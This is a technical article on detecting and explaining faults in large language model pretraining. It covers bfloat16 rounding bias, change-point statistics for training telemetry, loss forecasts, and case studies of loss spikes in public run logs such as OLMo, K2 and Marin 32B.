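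When the team restarted from step 160,000 with the new shuffle, the shift did not recur and validation losses improved. But the restart did not test the shuffle alone, because the team had also replaced some mathematical data that contained leaked test questions, and it later added Python code. The old shuffle is a convincing explanation for the shift, given the steady validation loss and the known weakness of the old formula, but the better validation losses may be due as much to the new data.

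### Comparing training and validation loss

Marin's case suggests a simple rule for deciding where to look first:

| Training loss | Loss on fixed validation text | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts | Steady | Training data, its order or the choice of scored tokens |
| Steady | Shifts | Format or processing of the validation text |
| Shifts | Shifts | Schedule, weights or arithmetic |

The rule can fail because data changes the weights. At step 190,000, Marin's learning rate had completed 94% of its decay, so badly ordered data could hardly affect the model in the remaining steps. The same data at the peak rate might have moved the validation loss too. A validation set can also lack the kind of text on which a model is getting worse. Both losses can also stay steady during a fault, as may have happened while StepFun's experts grew out of control.

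A more direct test is to run a checkpoint from before the shift, without further training, on batches from before and after it. The weights are the same for every batch, so if the loss still jumps, the cause must be the data or the scoring.

### Rounding errors that accumulate in the weights

Arithmetic faults originate outside the learning process, but they can cause lasting changes in the model. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) investigated a failure that users had reported for more than two years, in which the loss suddenly exploded after several thousand steps of training GPT-2 in bfloat16 with FlashAttention. They recorded the batches from a failing run and reused them in the same order, so that the data could not explain any difference between experiments.

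| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Process each sequence whole instead of in blocks | Fails |
| Use FlashAttention only in layer 2 | Fails |
| Use ordinary attention only in layer 2 | Stable |
| Compute the attention output in 32 bits | Stable |
| Do so for only six of layer 2's twelve heads | Stable |

The fault came from rounding in the attention output. To calculate gradients, FlashAttention multiplies each coordinate of a token's output by its gradient and adds up the products. If rounding causes an error e in this sum, the gradient of the query weights is wrong by an amount proportional to eR, where R is a matrix that depends on the token and its context. Qiu and Yao found that R was similar across tokens and training steps, so the errors pushed the weights along nearly the same direction.

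Unbiased errors would mostly cancel. A million random errors of size 1 typically add up to about 1,000, but if their average is 0.01 instead of zero, the bias alone adds up to 10,000. The errors were consistently positive in the 100 steps before the explosion that the researchers examined.

The bias arose when several tokens tied for the highest attention score. FlashAttention subtracts the highest score before taking exponentials, so each of these tokens gets a weight of exactly 1 before normalization. The kernel then adds their value vectors without scaling them. In the affected coordinates, most of these values were negative.

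Between 2 and 4, bfloat16 numbers are 1/64 apart, but between 4 and 8 they are 1/32 apart. The sum of two numbers from the lower range can therefore fall exactly halfway between two in the upper range. Standard rounding is designed to round such ties up about as often as down, but here small negative contributions from other tokens pushed the sum just past the halfway point, always in the same direction. In Qiu and Yao's example, the exact sum is −4.70399, just beyond the halfway point of −4.703125, so it rounds to −4.71875, an error of −0.015.

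To test the explanation, the researchers changed the number that the kernel subtracts when scores tie, so that every weight stays below 1. The change would not affect the result in exact arithmetic, but it prevented the explosion in a small GPT-2 model over 600,000 steps, with both AdamW and Muon. This is strong evidence that biased rounding caused the failure, though they studied only GPT-2 models. Before the explosion, the largest singular value of the attention weights in layer 2 grew abnormally, so logging this value for each layer would have identified layer 2 as the place to investigate.

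### An early sign in the updates

If rounding errors push the weights in one direction, recent updates should become concentrated before the weights themselves look unusual. Huang and colleagues tested this by corrupting the backward pass of attention in their 8-billion-parameter model. Bfloat16 stores seven binary digits after the leading one, and they kept two, one or none of them. They then measured the stable rank of the change in the attention weights over the last 500 steps:

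stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) ÷ σ₁²

where σ₁ is the largest singular value. Four equal singular values give a stable rank of 4. If one of them doubles, it falls to 1.75.

In the run that kept none of the digits, the updates had clearly changed by step 15,000:

| Measurement at step 15,000 | Compared with the healthy run |
|---|---|
| Stable rank of recent updates | 51% |
| Effective rank of recent updates | 87% |
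| Size of recent updates | 104% |
| Stable rank of the weights | 96% |
| Effective rank of the weights | 97% |

Loss and gradient norm were still falling, and the HellaSwag score was still improving. The loss started rising only near step 19,000, or near step 36,000 with one digit kept. The warning also pointed to the right part of the network, since router entropy was within 0.6% of the healthy run's at step 15,000.

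The change in the product of the query and key matrices was a more sensitive measure of the milder faults. At step 35,000, with one digit kept, its effective rank was 25.8% below the healthy value, compared with 16.6% for the separate updates. With two digits kept, the figures were 9.9% and 3.5%. Huang and colleagues report no upturn in loss for the two-digit run, so we cannot tell whether its deviation was an early warning or a false alarm.

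The experiment is a stress test because its errors were much larger than those in normal bfloat16 training. It also cut off digits, which always moves a number towards zero, instead of rounding to the nearest available value.

A real run also has no matching healthy run to compare with. Healthy updates can have a low rank too, so 51% means little without that comparison. In the healthy run, the effective rank of the updates rose and then levelled off, so a developer could watch for a sustained fall after that point, or for one layer's rank diverging from that of adjacent layers. Neither sign is as well supported as the comparison between runs, because a schedule change could also cause a fall.

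### Sudden numerical errors

Rounding can also ruin a run within a few steps. StepFun occasionally saw sharp loss spikes that training did not recover from. Resuming from a nearby checkpoint often avoided them, which made a fixed fault in the data or the weights unlikely. The developers suspected the repeated matrix multiplications that Muon uses to calculate each update. Their simulations showed that rounding errors in bfloat16 could accumulate and occasionally produce extreme values during this calculation.

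They switched only this calculation to float16, which stores ten bits after the leading one instead of seven, and the spikes did not recur. Together with the simulations, this is good evidence for the explanation, although rare, random spikes might also not recur by chance.

Faulty hardware can produce similar symptoms when a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. The effect depends on which bit is wrong. In bfloat16, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the last bit of the number turns it into about 0.504. The large error would probably cause an immediate spike, but the small one would pass unnoticed. If a damaged chip keeps making small errors in the same direction, they could accumulate as they do with biased rounding.

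Comparing the weights on different GPUs can miss such errors. If one GPU calculates a wrong gradient, the all-reduce mixes it into the average that every GPU receives, so their weights remain identical. A better check is to calculate the gradient of the same batch on two chips, using software that gives exactly repeatable results, so that any difference points to the hardware.

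## How can software find real changes in thousands of noisy measurements?

The rounding errors that ruined the GPT-2 runs were tiny at each step and did damage only because they added up. A lasting shift in a logged curve can also be smaller than the noise in any single reading. A change point is the time at which the distribution of a measured series changes, and statisticians had methods for finding one long before language models existed.

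### Adding up small deviations

Page (1954) introduced the best-known method in *Continuous Inspection Schemes*, a paper on industrial quality control. It is now called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". The software converts each reading to z, its distance from the normal level in standard deviations, and keeps a running sum:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

The allowance k is usually half the size of the shift that the developer wants to detect. While nothing changes, it keeps pulling the sum back to zero. After a lasting rise, the readings exceed k on average, so the sum grows until it passes a threshold h and raises an alarm. In this invented example, k is 0.5, h is 4, and the level rises by about one standard deviation at reading 5:

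| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 4.4 |

The alarm comes at reading 10, although no reading was more than 2.1 standard deviations above normal. A second sum that uses −z instead of z detects drops.

Detection delay is the time between a change and the alarm. The false-alarm rate is how often a method raises an alarm when nothing has changed. For independent, normally distributed readings, standard results give these averages for two-sided rules with k = 0.5:

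| Rule | Readings between false alarms | Readings needed to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One reading beyond three standard deviations | 370 | 44 |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 168 | 8 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 465 | 10 |
| CUSUM, h = 15 | About 10 million | 30 |

Raising h from 5 to 15 makes false alarms more than 20,000 times rarer but only triples the delay, so the method can, in principle, handle a very large number of series.

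### The probability of a recent change

CUSUM gives an alarm but no probability. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate the probability of every possible "run length", the number of readings since the last change. For each new reading x, the software does the following:

- For each run length r, calculate how probable x is, given the last r readings.
- Multiply the weight of r by that probability and by 1 − H, where H is the assumed chance of a change at any step. The result is the weight of r + 1.
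- Multiply the same products by H instead, and add them up to get the weight of a new run.
- Rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.

Suppose the prior probability of a change, H, is 1%, the old level is well known, and a new level would be distributed around it with a standard deviation three times that of the noise. A single reading three noise standard deviations above the old level raises the probability of a change to about 15%. A second reading of the same size raises it to 92%. An isolated spike therefore has a modest effect, but a sustained shift soon makes a change very likely.

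The number of possible run lengths grows with every reading, so practical versions drop the unlikely ones. In *Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints*, Titsias, Sygnowski and Chen (2020) consider the exact method too computationally demanding for neural networks, because it must average over every plausible setting of the weights. That objection applies when the network itself is used to model the training data. To track a single logged number, the software only has to estimate a mean and a variance, which takes little computation.

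### What goes wrong in a training log

If 10,000 series are independent and normally distributed, each has a 0.27% chance of being more than three standard deviations from its mean at a given step. Flagging every such value would produce about 27 false alarms per step, or 2.7 million over 100,000 steps. CUSUM with a threshold of h = 5 would still produce about 21 per step. Raising h to 15 would reduce this to about one every 1,000 steps across all the series.

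That calculation assumes that successive readings are independent. A weight norm hardly changes from one step to the next, so its readings are strongly autocorrelated. If neighbouring readings have a correlation ρ that fades at a constant rate with distance, n readings tell us as much about the average level as

n (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.99, 1,000 steps are worth about 5. A developer who treated them as independent would underestimate the error of their average by a factor of 14, and CUSUM would mistake slow wandering for a lasting shift.

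Dashboards can introduce correlation by smoothing the readings. Many draw a moving average that gives 99% of its weight to the previous average and 1% to the new reading. Even if the raw readings are independent, neighbouring points on the smoothed curve have a correlation of 0.99. A detector should therefore use the raw readings.

One remedy is to predict each reading from the previous one and test only the prediction error. With ρ = 0.99, this works very well for sudden jumps, because a jump of one standard deviation produces an error about seven times the usual size. But the next prediction already includes most of the jump, which then adds only 0.07 times the usual error. A shift of the same size that builds up over a few hundred steps never produces a large error.

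Both methods also assume that the level is constant before the change, but most training curves have a trend. Suppose the loss falls by 0.00001 nats per step and batch noise has a standard deviation of 0.004 nats. After 400 steps, the loss is one standard deviation below the old level, and CUSUM will raise a false alarm over ordinary learning. Decaying the learning rate causes the same false alarm sooner, because the loss also falls as the weights fluctuate less.

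### Pooling many series

A real change often moves many series at once, so combining them can reveal a shift too small to find in any one. If the software adds up the z values of all 10,000 series at one step, and the series are independent, the sum has a standard deviation of 100.

| Change | Shift in each affected series | Shift in the sum, in its own standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| One series rises | 10 | 0.1 |
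| 100 series rise | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 series rise | 0.3 | 3 |

CUSUM detects a change in a series by accumulating evidence over time. *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams* (Mei, 2010) runs it on each series and adds up the results. The sum is good for detecting weak, widespread changes, and it allows the series to change by different amounts. But when thousands of series haven't changed, their ordinary fluctuations can hide a change in only one. Taking the maximum of the results instead is good for detecting a large change in one place, such as one runaway expert.

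Xie and Siegmund (2013) addressed this in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* by assuming that only a small share p of the series is affected. If Uᵢ is the strength of the evidence for a rise in series i since a candidate change point, in standard deviations, and negative values count as zero, the combined score is

Σ ln(1 − p + p exp(Uᵢ² ÷ 2))

With p = 1%, a series at one standard deviation adds 0.006 to the score, and a series at five adds 7.9. Weak evidence therefore adds almost nothing to the score unless many series share it. Chen, Wang and Samworth (2022), in *High-dimensional, multiscale online changepoint detection*, test each series for shifts of several sizes and combine the results, which helps when the size and spread of a change are unknown in advance. The computation and memory needed for each new reading do not grow as the run gets longer.

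These methods are hard to use on telemetry mainly because series from the same network are not independent. A batch of difficult text can move the loss, the gradient norm and thousands of activation statistics together. Even an average correlation of 0.01 between pairs of series raises the standard deviation of the sum from 100 to about 1,000, so the widespread change in the last row of the table falls from 3 standard deviations to 0.3. A developer could first subtract the part of each series that batch loss predicts, or compare each layer with its neighbours, which process the same batch.

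### Limiting false discoveries

Sometimes developers need to know which series changed and can tolerate a few mistakes in the list. The standard procedure comes from Benjamini and Hochberg (1995). For each series, the software calculates a p-value, the probability of a reading at least as extreme if nothing had changed, and sorts the series from the smallest p-value to the largest. With m series and a tolerated share q of false discoveries, it finds the last rank i at which

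pᵢ ≤ q × i ÷ m

and flags all the series up to that rank. With 10,000 series and q = 10%, a lone series needs a p-value of 0.00001 or less. If 50 series pass, the cut-off for the fiftieth is 0.0005. The procedure therefore becomes more lenient when many series look unusual.

The procedure's guarantee applies to each test separately, and a run with one test per step may have 100,000 of them. If nothing has changed and the series are independent, the procedure still raises at least one false flag in 10% of tests, which would be 10,000 steps. It is more useful for a check every few thousand steps, or for finding the affected layers after another alarm has gone off.

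### Comparing a run with a forecast

If developers can predict the loss curve, they can subtract the prediction to remove most of the trend, then apply CUSUM to what is left. The formula for learning-rate schedules from Luo and colleagues could supply such a prediction. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma and colleagues, 2025) instead divides each loss curve by its final value and plots it against the completed fraction of training. When models of different sizes have the same amount of data per parameter and suitably matched optimizer settings, the curves nearly coincide. Small, finished runs can then serve as the baseline for a large one, and the researchers report that departures from the common curve gave an early sign of trouble. The software has to estimate the final loss of a run that is still in progress.

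Marin publishes a loss forecast before each large run. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a predicted loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of which process each token. The run finished within 1% of that forecast, according to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026). *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that a later model with 67 billion parameters also finished within 1% of its forecast, and that neither run had a loss spike. An earlier forecast for a 25-billion-parameter model was more accurate, with an error of at most 0.2%, and used 300 times less compute than the run itself, according to Marin's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*.

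These are good forecasts, but an alarm that allows a 1% error could still miss a real shift. One percent of a loss of 2.252 nats is 0.023 nats, roughly twice the rise in Apertus's loss after the switch to FP8. A developer can do better by watching for changes in the forecast error instead of its size. If the loss has been 0.015 nats below the forecast for a trillion tokens and then moves to 0.005 below it, the run has changed even though the forecast error is smaller.

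Choosing the width of the alarm band is also difficult. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi used a simulation based on data resembling Pythia's and found that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow when a forecast extends to much larger amounts of compute. An alarm based on them would go off too often in healthy runs.

Developers also change the run after making the forecast. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a public forecast of that model's Paloma score, based on runs 300 times smaller. Because the team planned to improve the model during training, it treats the forecast as a lower bound on performance. A good final score could therefore hide a fault that hurt performance less than an improvement helped it. The team marked five changes on the final loss curve: a new way of exchanging tokens between experts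 on different GPUs, two changes to the data and two increases in context length. After each change, the developers would need a new forecast or a fresh baseline. A forecast also has to assume the same data mixture as the run. Marin's 67-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture with more code than the 129-billion-parameter model's, and more code lowers the loss, so Dial warns against comparing their curves directly.

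### Holding the weights fixed

Another way to remove the trend is to stop the model from learning. Titsias and colleagues save a checkpoint and use it to score the next T batches while the main model trains on them. As in the checkpoint test described earlier, a shift in its scores points to the data. The software then tries every possible change point in the window, apart from those near its ends, and calculates

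Z = T ln S − n₁ ln S₁ − n₂ ln S₂

Here S is the variance of all T scores, and S₁ and S₂ are the variances of the n₁ scores before the candidate point and the n₂ scores after it. If the level shifts by one standard deviation halfway through 100 scores, the overall variance is 25% larger than the variance of each half, and Z is 100 ln 1.25, or 22. The software takes the largest Z in the window and reports a change if it exceeds a threshold.

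To limit false alarms over many windows, the method gives each one a smaller share of a total error budget δ. Window i gets

δᵢ = (1 − η) ηⁱ δ

and these shares can never add up to more than δ. With a budget of 5% and the default η of 0.99, the first window gets 0.05%. After 1,000 windows without a detected change, the share is down to about two in a hundred million. In a long, uneventful run, the test would therefore need ever stronger evidence.

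The researchers designed the method for continual learning, in which a network trains on a sequence of different tasks. They report that it consistently outperformed a version of Adams and MacKay's method applied to the same kind of scores, but they did not test it on language-model pretraining. It should suit problems like Marin's poorly shuffled data, but it cannot find a structural fault in the model being trained. Scoring every batch a second time would add about a third to the computation, while scoring 1% of the sequences would add about 0.3%.

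### Rules already in use

Some training software uses much simpler rules to react to unusual steps. In its 32-billion-parameter run, Marin compared the size of each update with the average over a rolling window of 128 steps. One rule shrank any update more than two standard deviations above the average, and another skipped such updates. The rules made the loss spikes milder but did not stop them.

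If update norms were independent and normally distributed, a two-sigma rule of this kind would act on about 2.4% of steps by chance, and skipping those steps would waste the same share of the run's computation. A six-sigma rule would almost never act by chance under the same assumptions. But real update norms have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the true rates have to be measured on healthy runs.

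The readings in a rolling window also change its threshold. If one reading ten standard deviations above the mean enters a window of 128, the threshold rises from 2 to about 2.7 of the original standard deviations until that reading leaves. If readings rise and stay high, after 128 steps the window contains only readings from the new level, and the rule treats them as normal. Such rules can limit the harm from a single bad step, but a developer can't use them to tell whether the network has settled into a worse state.

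*ZClip* (Kumar and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to the gradient norm. It tracks the norm's mean and variance with moving averages, and by default acts when a norm is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If a norm is z standard deviations above the mean, ZClip reduces it to 2.5² ÷ z standard deviations above. A norm five standard deviations above the mean therefore ends up 1.25 above it, and more extreme norms end up lower still. ZClip updates its averages with the reduced value so that a spike doesn't inflate them. If the norms were normally distributed, this rule would act by chance about once in 160 steps.

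Formal change-point methods have been easier to apply to hardware slowdowns. *FALCON* (Wu et al., 2024) uses Adams and MacKay's method to find changes in the time per training iteration, then compares the average times before and after each candidate point to discard brief fluctuations. Iteration time suits the method much better than loss does, because each step normally involves the same amount of work and the baseline is flat. Engineers can also check an alarm by testing the suspected GPU or network link, but there is no equally direct test for most changes inside a model.

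### Dividing a run into hidden states

A hidden Markov model describes the stretches of training between the boundaries that change-point methods look for. It assumes that a run is always in one of a few unobserved states, each with typical values for the measurements and a probability of moving to each of the others. Fitting alternates between estimating which state each checkpoint was in and updating the typical values and probabilities. A state with a 95% chance of continuing to the next checkpoint lasts 20 checkpoints on average.

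Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied this method to repeated training runs in *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics*. On some small tasks, some runs passed through extra states, which the researchers called detours, and took longer to converge. Van der Wal and colleagues later fitted a five-state model to their 50 PolyPythias runs, most of which went through similar phases.

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained Pythia models on the same 300 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted by one of three properties: the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, and the variety of verbs. They calculated 14 statistics from the weights at each checkpoint and fitted a single five-state model to the results from all the orders. Training went through the same sequence of states in every order, and only the time spent in each state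 differed.

Sorting also moved whole domains. In one case, it put more code early and more web text late. The shared sequence is therefore unlikely to come from the order of the data, but it could come from the learning-rate schedule, which was the same in every run.

The states may not be distinct stages, because the hidden-state model always divides a run into states, even if the run changes gradually. Suppose a weight norm rises steadily from 0 to 10. A five-state model could describe it with states centred on 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and every run with a steadily rising norm would pass through them in the same order. To check whether the boundaries are real, researchers could fit the hidden-state model and a smooth curve to some of the runs and test which better predicts the rest.

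These studies also used saved checkpoints and analyzed whole runs in retrospect. To use the method as a live monitor, developers would fit it to earlier runs and calculate the current state using only the readings so far. Boundaries between states that are clear in retrospect may then take several readings to confirm.

### Who reads the logs?

People still find faults that nobody thought to set an alarm for. In the month before the launch of Marin's 535-billion-parameter model, Dial looked through many plots by hand for surprises and found that in about one run in ten, the norm of the output matrix collapsed roughly once every 10,000 steps. The software calculated the norm incorrectly when several GPUs shared the matrix. The full run lasted about 390,000 steps, so the fault could have occurred dozens of times. A simple threshold on the norm would probably have caught it.

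OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) that its researchers had used Codex, its AI coding agent, to monitor and debug that model's training run. The announcement gives no detection delay or false-alarm rate. Open Athena offers a tool called mumwelt for asking questions about Marin's records, but does not describe it as a monitor for live runs. Unlike CUSUM, an agent can check an alarm against the schedule and the code. But an agent reading thousands of curves will also encounter chance movements, and it may offer a plausible explanation for each one.

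No published study appears to have tested any of these detectors on labelled events from large pretraining runs. The closest evidence comes from other settings, such as slow hardware and changes of task, or from faults that researchers created deliberately. Huang and colleagues, for example, corrupted training runs but did not count false alarms across many healthy ones.

Researchers could get the missing labels by deliberately causing more faults. When Dial used a particular optimizer for a small model's embedding table, the largest spike in its gradient norm was about 6 times the median. Raising the table's learning rate by 20% increased that to about 60 times, and raising it by 40% to about 700 times. Researchers could produce many such runs with little compute, record when each fault began, and mix them with healthy runs. They would need more than a handful, because a detector that catches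 five faults out of five could still have a true detection rate as low as 55% at 95% confidence.

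## What do the public logs of large runs show?

Some developers publish logs of their large runs, so researchers can study the many faults that occurred in them as well as faults they cause themselves. Most of the recorded faults are loss spikes. A good log shows which curve moved first, what the engineers tried and whether it worked, but it seldom shows why a fix worked or failed.

### Who has published what

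In the early logbooks, engineers wrote down what broke and how they responded. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists three from 2022: OPT-175B from Meta, GLM-130B from a Tsinghua University group, and BLOOM-176B from BigScience, an international research project. BigScience also documented a 108-billion-parameter trial in 2021. The OPT logbook is 114 pages long and covers about two months of training. OLMo developers told the newsletter Interconnects that they had used the records of OPT and BLOOM to learn what can go wrong.

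Later projects publish the curves too. The public dashboard for *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T*, an early OLMo model, shows training perplexity, test results, optimizer metrics and training speed. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 65-billion-parameter model with public logs, 140 checkpoints and the exact order of its training data. LLM360 also released checkpoints saved during two loss spikes, in *k2 loss spikes*. The same family includes K2-V2 and the six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which come with 380 checkpoints and logs of 58 training runs.

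### Stale averages in the optimizer

One explanation for loss spikes concerns the two running averages that Adam keeps for each weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square, called the second-moment estimate:

m ← β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g

v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g²

The update is the learning rate times m ÷ √v. If a weight's gradients stay tiny for a while, v decays, and the optimizer divides the next gradient of ordinary size by too small a number. Suppose v has fallen almost to zero and the gradient then returns to a constant value. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m recovers in tens of steps but v takes thousands, so m ÷ √v climbs to about 6.6 before settling back to 1. With β₂ = 0.95, it peaks at only 1.1.

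*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports this pattern in a transformer with about 10 million parameters. Before each of seven spikes, the norm of v for the embeddings and some attention weights shrank by a factor of 0.999003 per step. This factor is almost exactly β₂, as expected if new gradients were adding almost nothing to v. Lowering β₂ reduced the spikes.

A shrinking v can also make training unstable by raising the effective learning rate. In a valley with curvature h, plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh at each step. Once h exceeds 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an example with a two-parameter model. At η = 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, then the weights settle where the curvature is 2.01, just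 below the limit of 2.11. A spike can therefore end because the weights have moved to a flatter region. The paper treats the cause of spikes in large runs as an open problem.

Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, also blame Adam, but for a different reason. Adam works well if successive gradients are nearly independent. When a weight's gradient changes sign at random, much of it cancels in m, and with β₁ = 0.9 the typical size of m ÷ √v is 0.23. The ratio rises to 1 if the gradient keeps the same sign and size, because nothing cancels. If this happens to many weights at once, the update becomes about four times as long. Molybog and colleagues argue that such an update can be essentially unrelated to the direction that lowers the loss.

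"A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning" describes training runs of models with 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion parameters. The 7 and 30 billion models had no explosive spikes, the 65 billion model was moderately unstable, and the 546 billion model had prominent spikes, most of which recovered within about a dozen steps. All four runs used β₂ = 0.95, a setting at which an outdated v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, does little damage by itself. But the batch also grew from 2,048 sequences for the smallest model to 65,536 for the largest, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size. The researchers acknowledge that they would need a similar run with another optimizer to attribute the instability to Adam.

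### Large gradients

A more familiar explanation is that an unusual batch produces a large gradient, which pushes the weights too far. Gradient clipping should then help, because a clipped outlier adds little to Adam's averages. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why most spikes in their 65-billion-parameter run were harmless. The spikes usually came with large gradient norms, which clipping reduced to 1. In the destructive spikes, which could last more than 100 steps, some gradient norms were small, so clipping did not change those updates.

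Large gradients may also be a symptom of a spike, since a bad step leaves the network with a high loss and a lot to correct. *K2-Horizon* examines the timing in its largest model, which has 375 billion parameters and was trained in two phases with different data. The paper estimates how the chance of a spike at each step depends on earlier gradient norms, allowing for recent spikes and restarts. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the norm over the last ten steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second. Rises 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable effect. The paper doesn't count the late rise as a warning, because it may already be part of the spike.

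It would be a poor warning signal in any case, because spikes are rare even when it rises. The final trajectory of the first phase has 83 spikes in 210,000 steps, or about one in 2,500. A rise of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by 1.9, which brings the rate to about one in 1,300. If the effect compounds, a rise of three standard deviations would bring it only to about one in 370.

### Bad batches

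In 2022, Google's PaLM team tried to keep loss spikes from recurring by skipping batches. According to *COPUS* (2026), the team saw roughly 20 spikes in its 540-billion-parameter run, and each time went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipped the data that had set off the spike. Molybog and colleagues add that the team skipped 200 to 500 batches, and that the spikes did not recur. They also did not recur when the team later trained the model on the skipped batches. A batch can therefore help trigger a spike, but only when the weights and the optimizer are in a particular state.

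The *K2-Horizon* models provide another test because some of them trained on identical batches at every step. The counts below cover spikes that remained in the final runs.

| Pair with the same batches | Spikes |
|---|---|
| 7B and 32B | 403 and 100 |
| 3.7B and 36B mixture of experts | 225 and 30 |

If bad batches were enough to cause spikes, the counts within each pair should be similar. The models in the second pair even had the same peak learning rate. In the first pair, the 32-billion-parameter model had a quarter as many spikes as the 7-billion-parameter model. This also counts against a simple version of the argument in *SoftSignSGD(S3)* (2025), that larger models should spike more often because they have more weights that could receive an outsized update.

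Skipping batches did not help for long in Chen and colleagues' small models, and restoring the optimizer's earlier state also only postponed the next fast spike. This suggests that the weights account for at least some of the models' susceptibility to spikes.

### OLMo's recovering spikes and failed 70B run

*OLMo-7B-Twin-2T* had repeated loss spikes that its sister run did not. The loss always recovered quickly, so the team let the run continue. The team later believed that a bad random initialization of the weights was responsible. That would fit the spikes appearing in only one of two runs of the same kind, but the team describes no test of it on the dashboard, such as a restart with the same initial weights and a new data order.

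The OLMo team learned more from a failed 70-billion-parameter run in early 2024, which Dirk Groeneveld, who leads OLMo's pretraining, described in the Interconnects interview. The model stalled after 1.3 or 1.4 trillion tokens. Fast spikes became more frequent as training went on, and the gradient norm grew slowly. Whenever the norm reached about 0.4, training blew up. The team lowered the learning rate and increased the batch size, among other changes, but the norm soon returned to 0.4 and training blew up again.

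The team found the same two symptoms in its 7-billion-parameter model, even though that model trained successfully. Studying the problem at this size took much less compute, because a run of about 12 hours was enough to tell whether a change had reduced the symptoms. The team compared its model with Amber, an open LLM360 model with neither symptom, and tried changes one or two at a time until the curves were smooth.

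The biggest change in OLMo 2 was a simpler initialization that draws weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. The old initialization had looked better in tests of 100 to 200 billion tokens and became unstable only at around 2 trillion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model, so short tests would have led to the wrong choice. Groeneveld said he didn't know which of the team's changes were necessary, and he hoped to remove some in OLMo 3 in case they hurt performance.

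### Two long spikes at LLM360

The main stage of the 65-billion-parameter K2 run had 360 checkpoints over 1.4 trillion tokens, or one every 3.9 billion tokens. The first major spike began after checkpoint 160 and lasted about 34 checkpoints (about 130 billion tokens). The team restarted from checkpoint 160, and training returned to normal. The second major spike began at checkpoint 186 of the restarted run and lasted about 8 checkpoints (about 30 billion tokens).

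For each checkpoint from a spike, LLM360 also published a normal checkpoint with the same amount of training. Researchers can compare the damaged network with the healthy one and measure attention logits, activation norms or spectra that the original log may lack. The developers do not give a cause for either spike.

### Marin 32B

Marin gives the best account of a large run going wrong. The team scaled its recipe from 8 to 32 billion parameters and left out QK-Norm, which limits the size of attention logits. Its 8-billion-parameter run and a 70-billion-parameter trial had been stable without it.

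For about 70,000 steps, training went as expected, apart from many more loss spikes than before. Some outsiders who saw the public curves told the team that the run was doomed, while others said the spikes looked acceptable. The loss recovered quickly after each spike and was well below that of Marin's other models for the same compute, although the training data differed.

The team added more measurements and noticed that loss spikes typically came after steps with a large gradient norm. The norm was normally about 0.2, and gradients were clipped only when it exceeded 1, five times that level. At around step 56,400, the team lowered the clipping threshold to 0.2, but the spikes continued.

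Then the team found that spikes in the update norm always came before those in the gradient norm. An oversized update moves the weights to a worse point, where the next gradient is large. An update can be oversized while the gradient still looks normal only if v is too small or recent gradients are unusually well aligned. The order therefore fits both explanations in which Adam is the cause, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a large gradient comes first.

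From about step 72,200, the team began using the two rules described earlier, which shrink or skip unusually large updates, but the spikes continued. The team also accidentally turned off the shrinking rule from about step 74,000 to 80,000, which may have made the spikes worse.

At around step 80,000 came what Marin called the "Bad Spike". The jump in loss was tiny in absolute terms, no worse than earlier ones, but this time the loss did not return to its previous level. The team tried four ways to rescue the run:

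| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Skip the step that set off the spike | Did not solve the problem |
| Rebuild the optimizer's state, with a history of normal updates | Gradients were stable for a few thousand steps, then the spikes returned |
| Replace AdamW with Muon | The loss looked better at first, spiked a little later, and eventually kept rising |
| Add QK-Norm and warm up the learning rate again over 1,000 steps | The loss rose briefly, then the spikes disappeared |

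The team had not tuned Muon for this model, so the test wasn't entirely fair, but it still shows that replacing AdamW was not enough.

Adding QK-Norm to a half-trained model is a drastic change, because the heads have learned to work with queries and keys of particular lengths. The team kept the other weights and let attention adapt. Marin's retrospective says the loss recovered in about 10 billion tokens, while Marin's earlier post says 6.5 billion. At 33.6 million tokens per step, that is 200 to 300 steps, well within the new warm-up. The low learning rate probably helped the loss recover so quickly, but it can't explain the absence of spikes over the next 80,000 steps, or 2.7 trillion tokens.

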